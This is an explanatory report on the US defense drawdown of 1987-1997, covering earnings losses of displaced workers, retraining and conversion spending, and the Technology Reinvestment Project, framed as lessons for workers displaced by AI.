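# What post-Cold War defense conversion teaches about compensating workers displaced by AI

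## What displaced workers lose and how aid is judged

Defense conversion is the movement of firms, workers, technology and sites from military to civilian production. The United States attempted it at the end of the Cold War. Between 1987 and 1996 the country lost about 1.4 million private defense jobs, and the federal government promised those workers a managed transition to civilian work. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a related problem, since it can do a growing share of the tasks people are paid to do. To judge which kinds of help restore the livelihoods of workers displaced by government decisions or technology, one needs an estimate of what they lost and a fair way to tell whether a program gave any of it back.

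### Who counts as displaced

A displaced worker is someone who loses a steady job through no fault of their own because the employer closes, shrinks or abolishes the position. The official American count similarly covers people aged 20 and over whose plant or company closed or moved, who had too little work to do, or whose employer abolished their position or shift. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million people lost jobs this way between January 2023 and December 2025 after at least three years with the employer. Another 4.1 million lost jobs they had held for less time.

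Ordinary turnover is far larger than the displacement of long-tenured workers, which averages roughly 92,000 people a month over the three years counted. In June 2026 alone, 3.2 million Americans quit and employers laid off or discharged 1.8 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Most of the others who leave jobs do not need aid. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, judged that many job losses, perhaps most, bring little hardship. Birinci, Park and See (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, used Canadian records that give the reason for each separation and found that losses were larger and lasted longer after layoffs than after quits.

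People who were never hired fall outside the definition of a displaced worker. A graduate who would have started in a junior post if the firm had not stopped recruiting has no former job or wage. Her loss may be just as real, but surveys of displaced workers do not count her, and programs that base eligibility on a layoff notice cannot help her.

### What goes with the job

Displaced workers first lose their pay while they look for new work. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed long-tenured displaced workers in January 2026, 66.1 percent were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and the rest had left the labor force.

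Displaced workers who find new jobs often earn less than they did before. Kodrzycki (2007), in *Using Unexpected Recalls to Examine the Long-Term Earnings Effects of Job Displacement*, lists the reasons economists have found. Some skills, such as knowing one plant's machines and the people who run them, are worth money only to the employer or industry where the worker learned them. People who have stayed in a job for many years have usually found work that suits them especially well (economists call this a good match), and their next job may not. Some firms and unionized industries pay more than others for similar work, and a worker laid off from one of them loses that premium. Employers may also defer part of a worker's pay until late in their career, through seniority raises or pensions, and a worker laid off before then loses money they have in a sense already earned.

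Displaced workers also lose security. They tend to retire earlier, hold less stable jobs and have less health insurance, as Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) note in *Job Displacement and Mortality*. By matching the work histories of Pennsylvania men to federal death records, Sullivan and von Wachter found that mortality among long-serving men rose by as much as 100 percent in the years just after a layoff. If the excess lasted for life, it would shorten the men's lives by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because the recession of the early 1980s hit Pennsylvania unusually hard, and they expect smaller effects in most other times and places.

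### Measuring the earnings loss

The obvious measure, pay before the layoff minus pay after it, is wrong. Take a worker on $50,000 who would have risen to $55,000 by now and who earns $45,000 in a new job. The layoff costs that worker $10,000 a year, and a before-and-after comparison catches only half of it. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, therefore defined the loss against what the worker would have earned with the job intact. In simplified form:

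loss in year t = E(earnings in t, if never displaced) − E(earnings in t, if displaced)

Here E is the expected, or average, value, and both terms refer to workers who looked alike several years before the layoff. Time out of work counts as zero earnings. Researchers can't observe the first term for workers who lost their jobs, so they estimate it from a comparison group of similar workers who kept theirs.

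Jacobson and colleagues used quarterly data on 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers from 1974 to 1986. They followed 9,568 people who left an employer during the 1980s and 14,028 who stayed, all of whom had been with the same firm since at least 1974. The records did not show who had quit, so the three economists focused on workers who left firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak, reasoning that most of them had no choice. Six years after leaving, these workers still earned 25 percent less than expected from their old pay. Their earnings had begun to fall about three years before they left, partly because of temporary layoffs, so with only one year of earlier earnings, the economists would have estimated the loss at nearly half its true size.

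Pennsylvania's slump accounted for only part of the long-term loss. A labor market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced it by an estimated 30 percent.

Davis and von Wachter measured losses nationwide, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had held their jobs for at least three years and lost them in mass layoffs at firms with 50 or more employees. They added up each man's losses over two decades, discounting them by 5 percent a year because a smaller sum set aside today would grow to cover a later loss. The average man lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of his old pay. The loss was 1.1 years of pay for men displaced when national unemployment was below 5 percent, and 2.8 years when it was 8 percent or higher. Women with similar job tenure lost about 1.5 years of pay on average.

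None of these estimates covers workers displaced after 2005, but newer work mostly finds losses of similar size. Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025), in *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, estimate a long-run loss of 22 percent for Ohio workers displaced between 2002 and 2008. Recoveries can be better elsewhere. Using Swedish data, *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) finds that displaced workers earned 24 percent less than matched workers after one year and 8 percent less after ten.

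### Hours, wages or the employer?

Displaced workers can earn less because they work fewer hours, earn less per hour, or both, and their hourly wage can fall because the new employer pays everyone less. Each cause calls for different help. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) measured these causes separately in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*. Long-term losses came mainly from hourly wages, which dropped at displacement and recovered slowly. Losing a high-paying employer explained only 17 percent of the earnings losses. Seventy percent of the displaced workers moved to firms with the same pay premium or a higher one, yet they still took large wage cuts. More than half of the wage loss came from breaking the match between a particular worker and a particular employer.

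The employer's pay premium seems to matter more in manufacturing. Moore and Scott-Clayton attribute a quarter of the earnings loss to it across all their Ohio workers, and half among those laid off from manufacturing firms. Steering people toward well-paying companies might therefore help former factory workers a good deal, but office workers less. Neither result gives much reason to think that finding any new job quickly is enough.

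Averages also hide how unevenly the damage falls. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) examines firm closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. It finds that a minority of workers suffered catastrophic losses, which pulled up the average loss, while most recovered quickly. The underlying paper by the same economists, *Adjusters and Casualties*, reports very different outcomes even among people of the same age, sex and education who lost their jobs at the same firm. A flat payment set at the average loss would give most people more than they lost and the worst-hit far too little, and officials could not identify the worst-hit on the day of the closure.

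### A worked example

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year in a job that would have kept paying that amount, with no raises and no inflation. She loses the job, spends nine months out of work, and then earns 20 percent less than before for ten years, after which she catches up. She loses $37,500 during the nine months and $10,000 in each of the ten years that follow. If the $37,500 is left undiscounted and the annual losses are discounted at 5 percent, the first $10,000 shrinks to $9,524 and the last to $6,139.

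| | Nine months without pay | Ten years at 20% less | Total | In years of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | $37,500 | $100,000 | $137,500 | 2.75 |
| Discounted at 5% a year | $37,500 | $77,200 | $114,700 | 2.3 |

Her discounted loss is 2.3 years' pay, compared with a national average of 1.7 and 2.8 in the worst years. If her pay never caught up and the gap lasted twenty years, the discounted loss would reach about $162,000.

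About two-thirds of the discounted loss for the worker in the table comes after she returns to work. In *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses Through Retraining*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2011) put the share higher, at around 85 percent, for a forty-year-old whose pay falls permanently from $48,000 to $36,000. Unemployment insurance, the standard public response, addresses only the smaller part, the earnings lost while out of work. At the paper's rate of 47 percent of former pay for six months, the worker in the table would receive $11,750, or a tenth of her discounted loss.

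The same arithmetic gives a rough dollar value for different kinds of success. A job-search service that got her into the $40,000 job five weeks sooner would be worth about $3,800 to her. Halving the wage gap for the full ten years would be worth $38,600.

### Two kinds of help, and one test

Compensation is money that makes up for part of a loss, whether or not the worker finds a new job. Adjustment assistance, such as training, job-search help or a moving allowance, is meant to get the worker into new work. Governments often combine the two in one package, though they can fail in different ways. A check for $20,000 replaces $20,000 of lost pay as soon as it arrives. The doubts about it concern who receives it, how much of the loss it covers and whether it leads some people to put off looking for work. A training course doesn't replace any pay by itself, so it is worth something only if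 the worker ends up better off than she would have been without it.

The case for compensation rests partly on fairness and partly on politics. In the 2011 paper, Jacobson and colleagues point out that long-serving workers bear a disproportionate share of the cost of changes that benefit most people, such as freer trade or new technology. Unless someone insures them against the loss, they have good reason to oppose such changes. This argument holds even where retraining and counseling could not raise their wages.

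Both kinds of help should be judged by how recipients' earnings and security compare, over several years, with those of similar workers who also lost their jobs but did not get the help. Measuring the loss from a layoff requires a different comparison group, similar workers who kept their jobs. Programs need to be followed for several years because training keeps people out of work at first and raises their earnings later, if at all, while a quick placement can look successful in the first few months and end in another layoff. Davis and von Wachter report that displaced workers' jobs remain less stable for up to ten years.

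Much of the argument is over which workers to compare the displaced with. Kodrzycki studied Massachusetts workers who were laid off in the early 1990s, some of them from defense-dependent industries, and who had signed up for federal help. She compared those who permanently lost their jobs with the few whose old employers unexpectedly called them back, rather than with people who had never faced a layoff. This was a more demanding comparison because the recalled workers also had lower pay or shorter hours at first. Ten years later, the permanently displaced earned 11 to 17 percent less than the recalled, a smaller gap than the Pennsylvania estimates. Aid programs are usually hard to judge because people choose whether to enroll. Those who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, or may have worse prospects, and either difference can be mistaken for an effect of the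 course. Assigning places by lottery removes this problem, if officials will accept it.

Agencies tend to publish a simpler measure, the placement rate, which is the share of participants who found work. Suppose two programs each enroll 100 people and place 70 in jobs. In the first town, 66 of 100 similar workers found jobs without the program, so it raised the number employed by four. In the second, 75 did, perhaps because they were applying for jobs while the participants were in class, so the program lowered the number employed by five. A third program, in a town with little work, places only 50 of 100, but only 35 of the comparison group found jobs. It raised the number employed by 15, the most of the three, despite having the lowest placement rate. If each program spent $5,000 per person, the first could advertise a cost of about $7,100 per placement, but its cost per additional participant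 employed was $125,000.

A 70 percent placement rate means little on its own. Among long-tenured displaced workers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were back at work in January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. A 70 percent rate would therefore be slightly below the national rate for the younger group and well above it for the older group. This comparison is rough because the survey mixes people displaced a month earlier with people displaced three years earlier.

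A placement rate also doesn't measure what the new job pays. Among displaced workers who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. The worker in the example, hired at $40,000 after nine months, would count as a placement on her first day, with about $77,000 of her loss still to come.

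## What happened to American defense workers after 1987

During the defense drawdown, from 1987 to the late 1990s, American military spending and defense employment fell after a boom in which defense manufacturers had added some 815,000 jobs. Powers and Markusen (1999) report in *A Just Transition?* that private employment dependent on military spending fell 40 percent, from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996. About 922,000 of the lost jobs were in manufacturing, equal to nearly 5 percent of the entire US manufacturing workforce in 1987.

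These figures are estimates, because no one keeps a register of defense jobs. Economists estimate how many jobs at contractors and their suppliers Pentagon spending supports, and their results differ. For the 1987 peak, *Reemploying Defense Workers* (Thomas, Glass and Smith 1993), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), gives nearly 3.4 million. The Defense Budget Project, a private research group that Kodrzycki cites, gives almost 3.7 million. The net loss of 1.4 million jobs may also differ from the number of people laid off, because companies also shrink when people retire or leave for other work, and a company can lay off machinists while it hires programmers. One tally counted 164,000 layoffs in the industry in 1993 and 235,000 in 1994.

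The drawdown was slow relative to the size of the economy. Thomas and colleagues calculate that military spending fell by 4.3 percentage points of gross domestic product in the three years after the Korean War, and by 3.9 points in six years as the Vietnam War wound down. The 1993 plans spread a fall of about 3 points over the eleven years from 1987 to 1998. That is roughly 0.3 points a year, compared with 1.4 after Korea and 0.65 after Vietnam.

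Private defense employment fell by only about 35,000 a year in 1988 and 1989, then by 207,000 a year from 1990 to 1992 and by an estimated 250,000 in 1993. The heavy layoffs began around the time of a recession and continued through the weak recovery. They also hit some workers much harder than others. At thirteen large contractors that answered a Congressional Budget Office survey, managers made up 13 percent of the workforce but only 5 percent of the people laid off in 1991. Hourly workers earning less than $12.50 made up about 15 percent of the hourly workforce but half of hourly layoffs, perhaps because union contracts protected workers with the most seniority.

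### Where the jobs disappeared

Much of the job loss was concentrated in a few places. The Los Angeles region lost 127,000 aerospace jobs between 1988 and 1994, or 45 percent of its total. St. Louis lost 15,000 defense jobs and Long Island 20,000 between 1988 and 1993, and Connecticut lost 28,000 in aircraft, shipbuilding and ordnance between 1989 and 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Bracing for the ‘Build-Down’* (1989) reported that Southern California had lost more than 100,000 jobs in an earlier slump, between 1970 and 1973, as the Apollo moon program and the Vietnam War were ending, and predicted that the new round would hurt less.

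Kodrzycki estimates that defense cuts at private firms and military bases eliminated 1.7 percent of all jobs in New England between 1989 and 1994, compared with 1.1 percent nationally. The cuts accounted for almost a third of the region's net job loss.

Having several contractors nearby had once protected defense workers. When one contractor ran short of orders, its employees could move to another without selling their homes, as Thomas and colleagues explain. Once every contractor in a region was cutting jobs at the same time, these workers competed for the remaining local jobs. In New London County, Connecticut, the submarine builder Electric Boat laid off more than 6,000 people after 1989, and manufacturing employment fell from 32,000 to 22,000 by 1996. A new casino became the largest employer of the former shipyard workers, but most of its jobs paid less than their old ones and did not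 use their skills.

### Where the conversion money went

In March 1993 President Clinton announced a plan to spend $19.3 billion on defense conversion over five years. Powers and Markusen later added up $16.7 billion in conversion-related programs and payments for 1993 to 1997. Their figures are grouped by purpose below.

| Purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and industry programs | 11,752 | 70% |
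| Departing soldiers and civilian Defense Department employees | 3,430 | 21% |
| Community aid, including help for Energy Department workers | 1,152 | 7% |
| Merger and restructuring costs repaid to contractors | 179 | 1% |
| Retraining displaced private defense workers | 159 | 1% |
| Total | 16,672 | 100% |

The Pentagon reimbursed contractors more for merger costs than the government spent on retraining the private-sector defense workers who had lost their jobs.

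Most of the technology money went to research and development. About $6.8 billion paid for "dual-use" projects, which involved technology with both military and civilian uses. That included $1.4 billion for the Technology Reinvestment Project, the best-known attempt to draw defense firms into civilian markets. Several agencies received another $3.4 billion in new spending for areas such as aeronautics, fast computers, "intelligent" highways and environmental technology. The rest went to the Commerce Department's technology institute and to shipbuilding.

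Thomas and colleagues advised Congress to judge its spending on dual-use programs as technology policy, since it could do little for displaced workers in the near term. They compared the $881 million Congress had set aside for these programs in 1993 with the similar budget of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos supported perhaps 16,000 jobs, counting its suppliers, while the country was losing about 250,000 private defense jobs that year.

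The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as conversion. It falls to $13.3 billion without the $3.4 billion for general high technology, and to $4.7 billion if only aid to people and communities is included. Retraining for private defense workers makes up just over 3 percent of even that smaller amount.

The $159 million is partly an estimate. It consists of $75 million in 1993 and about $20 million a year after that, based on the grants actually made. It excludes unemployment insurance and much of the help that local agencies offered all displaced workers. The White House had expected defense workers to draw about $178 million a year from the general program for laid-off workers, and Clinton planned on $1.5 billion for their retraining between 1994 and 1997. The general program grew to $1.35 billion for 1998 alone, but Powers and Markusen list only $84 million for displaced defense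 workers from 1994 to 1997.

By a rough calculation, the government spent far more per lost job on its own employees than on private defense workers. Thomas and colleagues projected that 815,000 private defense jobs and 555,000 military and civilian Pentagon jobs would disappear between 1992 and 1998. Divided by those projections, the spending comes to about $200 for each private job and $6,200 for each public one. Part of the gap arose because the government was the soldiers' employer, and much of the money went to early retirement, separation pay and health coverage, which private workers would have had to get from their own companies. But most of the private jobs existed only because the government had been buying weapons.

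### Who found work again

No one had a national sample of displaced defense workers, as Powers and Markusen point out, so the evidence comes from New England, California and a few plants.

The most detailed study is Kodrzycki's *The Costs of Defense-Related Layoffs in New England* (1995). She obtained state records on 5,001 people who had lost jobs with defense contractors or at military bases in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont and had signed up at government assistance centers. The records covered who found work through a center, how long it took and what the job paid, but not what happened to people who stopped coming, some of whom may have found jobs on their own. They also left out people who never asked for help, who could include both those who found work fastest and those who gave up or retired.

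Paul Ong and Janette Lawrence of UCLA tracked laid-off California aerospace workers through unemployment insurance claims and the records of California employers. This method does not depend on who seeks help or answers a questionnaire, but it cannot distinguish people without work from those who have taken jobs in another state. The Los Angeles Times article *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry* describes their results.

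Powers and Markusen also bring together three smaller surveys. Two covered people laid off by the electronics firm Unisys in Flemington, New Jersey, and by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis. In the third, the machinists' union surveyed 715 of its members who had worked for Lockheed Martin in Georgia or Boeing in Seattle.

| Workers | Known to be back at work | Pay in the new job |
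|---|---|---|
| New England, sought help (Kodrzycki) | 49% after 18 months | 18% lower per hour (median) |
| California aerospace, laid off in 1989 (Los Angeles Times) | About 50% after two years | 33% lower for about a third of the group; close to old pay for 17% |
| Unisys (Powers and Markusen) | 27% after one year | 46% lower (average) |
| McDonnell Douglas (Powers and Markusen) | 45% after one year | 44% lower (average) |
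| Machinists' union (Powers and Markusen) | 65%, interval not given | 20% lower (average) |

Differences between the groups explain some of this range. Half of the Unisys workers were in retraining a year after the layoff, so many of them were not yet available for work. Only 132 people took part in that survey. If 27 percent of them had jobs, the average pay cut of 46 percent is based on about 35 people. The machinists' results look better partly because their old employers had called 23 percent of them back. Many of the machinists may not have been defense workers, since the military bought only about half of the aerospace industry's output in the early 1990s.

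The machinists were also more likely to return to familiar work. Some 42 percent found production jobs, compared with 13 percent at Unisys.

None of these studies compared the displaced workers with workers who kept their jobs, so none measures the full earnings loss. In all of them, a large minority of workers, and in several groups a majority, had no known job a year or more after the layoff. In New England, 56 percent of those under 35 had found work after 18 months, compared with 31 percent of those aged 55 or over. The older workers were also twice as likely to have stopped using the center.

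Even engineers had trouble finding new work. Thomas and Ong (2002), in *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers*, found that engineers displaced from California's aerospace industry were unemployed for long periods and earned less when they found work. In the UCLA study, 41 percent of engineers laid off in 1991 and 1992 were out of work for 27 weeks or more, about the same share as among workers over 55. A 64-year-old engineer who had earned $60,000 to $80,000 a year told the Los Angeles Times that a sporting goods store had offered him $5 an hour.

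### What the new jobs paid

The median worker in Kodrzycki's sample earned $13.77 an hour before the layoff. The new jobs paid a median of $10.90. Of those who found work, 64 percent took a noticeable cut in hourly pay and 16 percent got a raise. Nearly a quarter took a cut of 40 percent or more. Among workers laid off before 1993 who found a job, the median search lasted 11 months. These figures are close to those in the previous section's worked example.

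College graduates found new work no faster than people with only a high school diploma, but they typically lost 7 percent of their hourly wage, compared with 23 percent. Former professionals, technicians and managers, many of them engineers, searched for a median of 13 months, compared with 11 for production workers, but they kept 90 percent of their old pay, compared with 82 percent for production workers. High school dropouts found jobs faster than similar workers with more schooling but took larger pay cuts. Kodrzycki suspected that they could not afford to wait for a better job.

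Workers' new pay also depended heavily on which industry they moved into. Among the re-employed workers from Massachusetts and Vermont, 93 percent had come from manufacturing, but only 41 percent went back to it. Those who found another manufacturing job typically kept 89 percent of their old pay, compared with 72 percent for those who went elsewhere.

New employers did not value everything defense workers had learned. Kodrzycki calculates that when two defense workers of the same age, sex and education moved to new jobs, a difference of a dollar an hour in their old wages shrank to about 40 cents. The other 60 cents might have rewarded a specialized kind of welding, seniority or union membership, none of which a new employer had much reason to pay for. Workers who went back to their old employers kept 21 percentage points more of their former wage than comparable workers who went to new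 ones.

These are starting wages, and some people would have got raises after a few months. But comparing them with the last wage misses any fall in pay before the layoff, and hourly pay leaves out the months without work. Three-quarters of the new jobs came with some health or pension benefit, though officials at the centers said the new employers often contributed less than the old ones.

### Were defense workers worse off than others?

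Isolating the effect of having worked in defense requires comparing these workers with people displaced from other industries at the same time and place. RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* (1996) attempted this comparison for California's aerospace workers. A journal article on the same question, Schoeni and Dardia's *Special Government Assistance to Defense-Dependent Industry Workers* (1998), used the state's administrative records to compare aerospace workers with workers from other industries that make durable goods, such as machinery. Some aerospace workers suffered badly, but aerospace workers did not fare appreciably differently from the other durable-goods workers.

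National data also suggest that displaced defense workers fared about the same as other displaced workers, though this evidence is weaker. Thomas and colleagues found that in late 1990 about 17 to 18 percent of people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs used up their unemployment benefits, whether or not they had worked in defense. The rates rose for both groups in 1991 but stayed close. These data exclude California, which had some of the largest losses, because it did not take part in the program that collected them. The CBO team also gathered information on 13,110 former defense workers from training centers in nine states. Sixty percent of them had taken a pay cut in their new jobs, compared with 61 percent of all participants in the same federal program. The centers were not a random sample and, like the New England ones, served only people who came for help.

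Kodrzycki reached a gloomier view by comparing her sample with national surveys of workers displaced in the 1980s. In New England, 64 percent of re-employed defense workers earned less than 95 percent of their old hourly pay, compared with 45 percent of displaced workers in the national surveys. But New England had just been through its worst recession since the 1930s, which would have hurt anyone looking for work there. The California comparison is better because it compares defense workers with other manufacturing workers in the same state. It suggests that the main problem was losing a well-paid factory job in a weak labor market, whether or not the job was in defense.

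That finding does not mean defense workers did well. Schoeni and Dardia took the finding as a reason to doubt the need for special programs, while Powers and Markusen concluded that all displaced manufacturing workers needed more help than they were getting.

### Was growth the best remedy?

Thomas and colleagues argued in 1993 that the best solution for displaced defense workers was a growing economy rather than more government programs. They reasoned that if the economy returned to full capacity, it would add about 2 million jobs a year through 1997, more than any conversion budget could create, and the yearly loss of defense jobs would offset only about 12 percent of that gain. But they warned that defense workers might still struggle to find jobs equivalent to those they had lost.

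The recovery helped people find work. Of the New England workers who lost their jobs in 1991 or earlier, 22 percent had found new ones through a center within 12 months, compared with 43 percent of those laid off in 1992, when the region's employment began to grow again. After two years the figures were 48 and 63 percent. The records exaggerate the improvement because they leave out some people from the earlier group who found work quickly. But Kodrzycki's statistical analysis also shows that local conditions mattered. Among workers with the same age, schooling and other characteristics, the chance of finding a job in any given period was about a fifth lower when the county's unemployment rate was one percentage point higher at the time of the layoff.

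The gains did not continue steadily. Of the workers laid off in 1993, only 35 percent had found jobs after 12 months, although the economy was stronger. Officials at the centers explained that layoffs were by then reaching older and more specialized workers, who had kept their jobs in earlier rounds because of seniority and were harder to place.

Growth did less to restore pay. In the main federal program for laid-off workers, which served people from all industries, the share of participants who found jobs rose from 69 percent in 1992 to 72 percent in 1995. But in both years their average wage was about 9 percent lower than before the layoff ($9.30 against $10.20 in 1992, and $10.70 against $11.80 in 1995). Powers and Markusen, writing near the height of the boom, estimated that most workers displaced from defense industries between 1987 and 1997 still earned less than before, and that a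 sizable minority had lost at least half their earnings. Their estimate relies on local studies from the first half of the decade, so it is weak evidence of how far wages recovered later.

Kodrzycki's later study of Massachusetts workers, not all of them from defense, is a better test because it followed people through the whole boom. Those who had permanently lost their jobs were still behind ten years later.

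The new jobs were different from the ones defense workers had lost. The Center for Urban Policy Research (1996) judged that the growing industries in Los Angeles, including entertainment, clothing and business services, could not replace the high-quality jobs that defense firms had cut. Growth was also uneven across regions. In Aroostook County, Maine, where Loring Air Force Base had closed, unemployment was still above 11 percent when New England as a whole was recovering.

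Timing was another reason. Couch, Jolly and Placzek studied wage records in Connecticut and found, according to UConn Today, that people who lost their jobs in a recession had lower earnings for years, while those laid off in better times had negligible long-term losses. About half of the private defense jobs lost between 1987 and 1996 were gone by 1992, before the boom had properly begun. As the contractors' main customer, the government had some control over how fast orders fell. Delaying some of the cuts by two or three years might have done more for the workers than $159 million of retraining, though it would have meant paying for weapons the Pentagon no longer wanted.

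Displaced defense workers would probably have lost earnings even in a stronger job market, since Davis and von Wachter found substantial losses among men displaced when unemployment was low.

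## Converting defense firms to civilian products

Firm-level conversion aims to prevent job loss, whereas retraining and job-search help usually begin after it. In the strict sense, conversion means that a company keeps its plant and workforce but makes a different product for a different customer. Markusen and Hill (1992) write in *Converting the Cold War Economy* that the aim is to lose as few jobs as possible in each area and, where feasible, in each plant. A worker whose plant converts keeps earning a wage and keeps her seniority and plant-specific skills, which Kodrzycki found that new employers in New England mostly would not pay for.

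Much of what companies called diversification did not meet this definition. A contractor could sell its defense division, buy a civilian company or export more weapons without putting a civilian product into a shrinking plant. A fall in a company's share of defense sales is therefore weak evidence that it protected its workers. Hughes Electronics of Los Angeles cut its defense share from 75 percent in 1990 to 40 percent in 1995, partly by selling home satellite dishes, but laid off more than 14,000 people, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. Powers and Markusen report that between 1989 and 1997, Unisys's defense share fell from 20 to 3 percent and its workforce shrank by 60 percent, while Textron's defense share fell from 23 to 10 percent and its workforce grew by 10 percent.

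### Why weapons makers struggled in civilian markets

A large contractor had one main customer, the Pentagon, which specified what it wanted and cared more about performance and timely delivery than about cost. Contractors organized themselves to design a few very complex systems, while civilian manufacturers make large volumes at low unit prices. Suppose a plant spends $10 million a year on engineers, testing and paperwork. If it builds ten radar systems a year, that overhead adds $1 million to each, which a military buyer may accept. If it switches to making 100,000 car sensors a year, the same overhead adds $100 to each, and a competitor will undercut it.

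Contractors also had little experience finding customers. Massachusetts officials who worked with small defense firms concluded that the firms needed to learn marketing, strategic planning and commercial pricing. The large companies that served both defense and civilian markets had separate divisions for each, and Markusen and Hill note that few people or product ideas moved between them.

After the Vietnam War, Grumman tried to build buses and several other contractors entered the mass transit market. They ran into so many problems that many observers decided military companies were too specialized, or too used to a generous customer, to compete. Markusen and Hill reply that this judgment rests on the failures, because a company that converts successfully stops being a defense contractor and drops out of view. They mention a company that had earned 85 percent of its sales from missile sensors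 and moved into car parts. They also point to 1945, when industry switched to civilian production with little hardship, although carmakers and many others could then return to products they had sold before the war. Neither the successes nor the failures cited establish a success rate, and no one seems to have counted both.

Even when a contractor found a civilian product, its workers did not always get to make it. The U.S. Department of Labor described several such cases in a 1997 evaluation. In one, Lockheed Martin's control-systems plant in Johnson City, New York, set up a commercial unit and hired 35 people from outside the defense industry to start it, paying them lower hourly rates than it paid for defense work. The company hoped to transfer defense workers to the unit later.

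### Why managers chose mergers and layoffs

When Markusen and Hill wrote, defense firms were already conceding that they would probably respond to large cuts by closing plants and laying people off. New civilian products were risky, and neither the government nor shareholders gave managers much reason to develop them. General Dynamics openly preferred to wait for the military budget to rise again. Between 1989 and 1997 its sales fell by 67 percent and its workforce by 72 percent, and it still got 90 percent of its revenue from defense. Yet Powers and Markusen put the annual return on its stock at 29 percent, enough to turn $100 invested at the end of 1989 into about $770 eight years later, compared with about $330 in the broad stock market.

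The Pentagon encouraged defense companies to merge. At a 1993 dinner that the industry later called "the Last Supper," Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, reportedly told executives to reduce capacity and suggested merging to do so. The Pentagon also agreed to repay some of the costs of merging because it expected merged companies to charge less for weapons. It expected to pay $775 million for five mergers, about a tenth of it for severance pay and services to workers. Companies did not have to prove that they had achieved the savings, and Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found savings of only 15 to 25 percent of what they had promised. The $179 million in the previous section's table covers only payments up to September 1996. Foreign Policy In Focus puts the total subsidy at $1.8 billion.

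Powers and Markusen argue that these policies rewarded companies for staying in the weapons business and cutting staff. At nine major contractors, sales fell by 5.7 percent between 1989 and 1997 while employment fell by more than 11 percent, so lower sales cannot explain all the lost jobs. But the comparison doesn't show how many were due to mergers. Contractors were also adopting leaner production methods and agreeing to have exported weapons built partly in the buyer's country. Wall Street was pressing companies in many industries to concentrate on one line of business, so some of the mergers would probably have happened without a subsidy.

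### The Technology Reinvestment Project

President Clinton's main attempt to counter these incentives was the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP), which cost $1.37 billion from 1993 to 1997. Clinton presented it as a way to replace lost defense jobs with skilled, well-paid civilian ones. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran it. According to GAO's *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995), companies had to compete for the money, pay part of the cost and lead the partnerships that did the work.

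Labor unions persuaded Congress to let them apply for funding, but two other proposals they made to protect jobs failed. One would have made job retention a criterion for judging applications, and the other would have given extra money to companies that kept or added workers. Officials told union representatives that "this isn't about jobs." According to Powers and Markusen, many in the administration privately doubted that contractors with high overheads could ever compete in civilian markets, and wanted them to learn low-cost methods from commercial partners instead.

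Over time the Pentagon narrowed the project to bringing commercial technology into weapons. Members of Congress complained that it was not military enough, although researchers who reviewed its awards found that more than 80 percent had a strong defense focus. The project's budget fell from $472 million in 1993 to $195 million in 1996. For 1997, $85 million went to a successor program limited to military uses of commercial technology.

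Only about a fifth of the money, some $280 million, went to civilian technology. That is less than 2 percent of the conversion budget described in the previous section. Powers and Markusen's *A Just Transition?*, Foreign Policy In Focus and The American Prospect all give this estimate, but they are not independent sources. The figure in *A Just Transition?* comes from a study that Greg Bischak co-wrote. Bischak also wrote the Foreign Policy In Focus article, and a co-author of *A Just Transition?* wrote the American Prospect piece. All of these writers favored more civilian spending, and the line between civilian and military technology is partly a matter of judgment.

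The project's defenders reply that critics held it to the wrong standard. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says high expectations helped the project through Congress and then burdened it with goals it was never designed to meet. The Pentagon had been funding dual-use technology since the early 1980s to draw on cheaper, faster-moving commercial industries and, as GAO reported, to rely less on specialized suppliers. Congress required the project to be capable of equipping the armed forces. The White House's *Technology Reinvestment Project* page lists joint research and an integrated civilian and military industrial base among the project's aims. According to SSTI, a group that follows technology policy, the Defense Department later reviewed 112 of the 133 technology-development projects and judged the program beneficial, though it was reviewing its own work.

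This reply is a convincing defense of the officials who ran the project, but a weaker one of Clinton, who had sold it as a source of jobs. The Pentagon's strategy even worked against some defense workers, because they were employed by the specialized suppliers it wanted to depend on less. The TRP also spent so little on converting defense firms that it is weak evidence that subsidies cannot convert them.

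A few of its grants did go to companies trying to keep their workers. Chandler Evans, a maker of aircraft fuel controls in West Hartford, Connecticut, with about 400 employees, received $2 million from the TRP and a $1.5 million state loan to develop a new fuel pump. At the same time, it reorganized production and retrained its staff. Within three years the defense share of its business fell from 75 to 25 percent, and it called back some laid-off workers. Yet Powers and Markusen report that the pump had not found a market. The company was selling more of its other civilian products, which suggests that the reorganization helped more than the technology did.

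### Training workers before a layoff

The Labor Department tested that approach on a small scale. Its usual program for displaced workers could not help people who still had jobs, and the notice that employers must give before a mass layoff usually left too little time to turn a company around. Between 1992 and 1995, the department funded nine projects to work with defense firms before they laid people off. One project only held discussion meetings. The other eight served 88 firms with about $5.3 million in grants, or roughly $61,000 per firm, though two of those projects spent part of their money on workers who had already lost their jobs.

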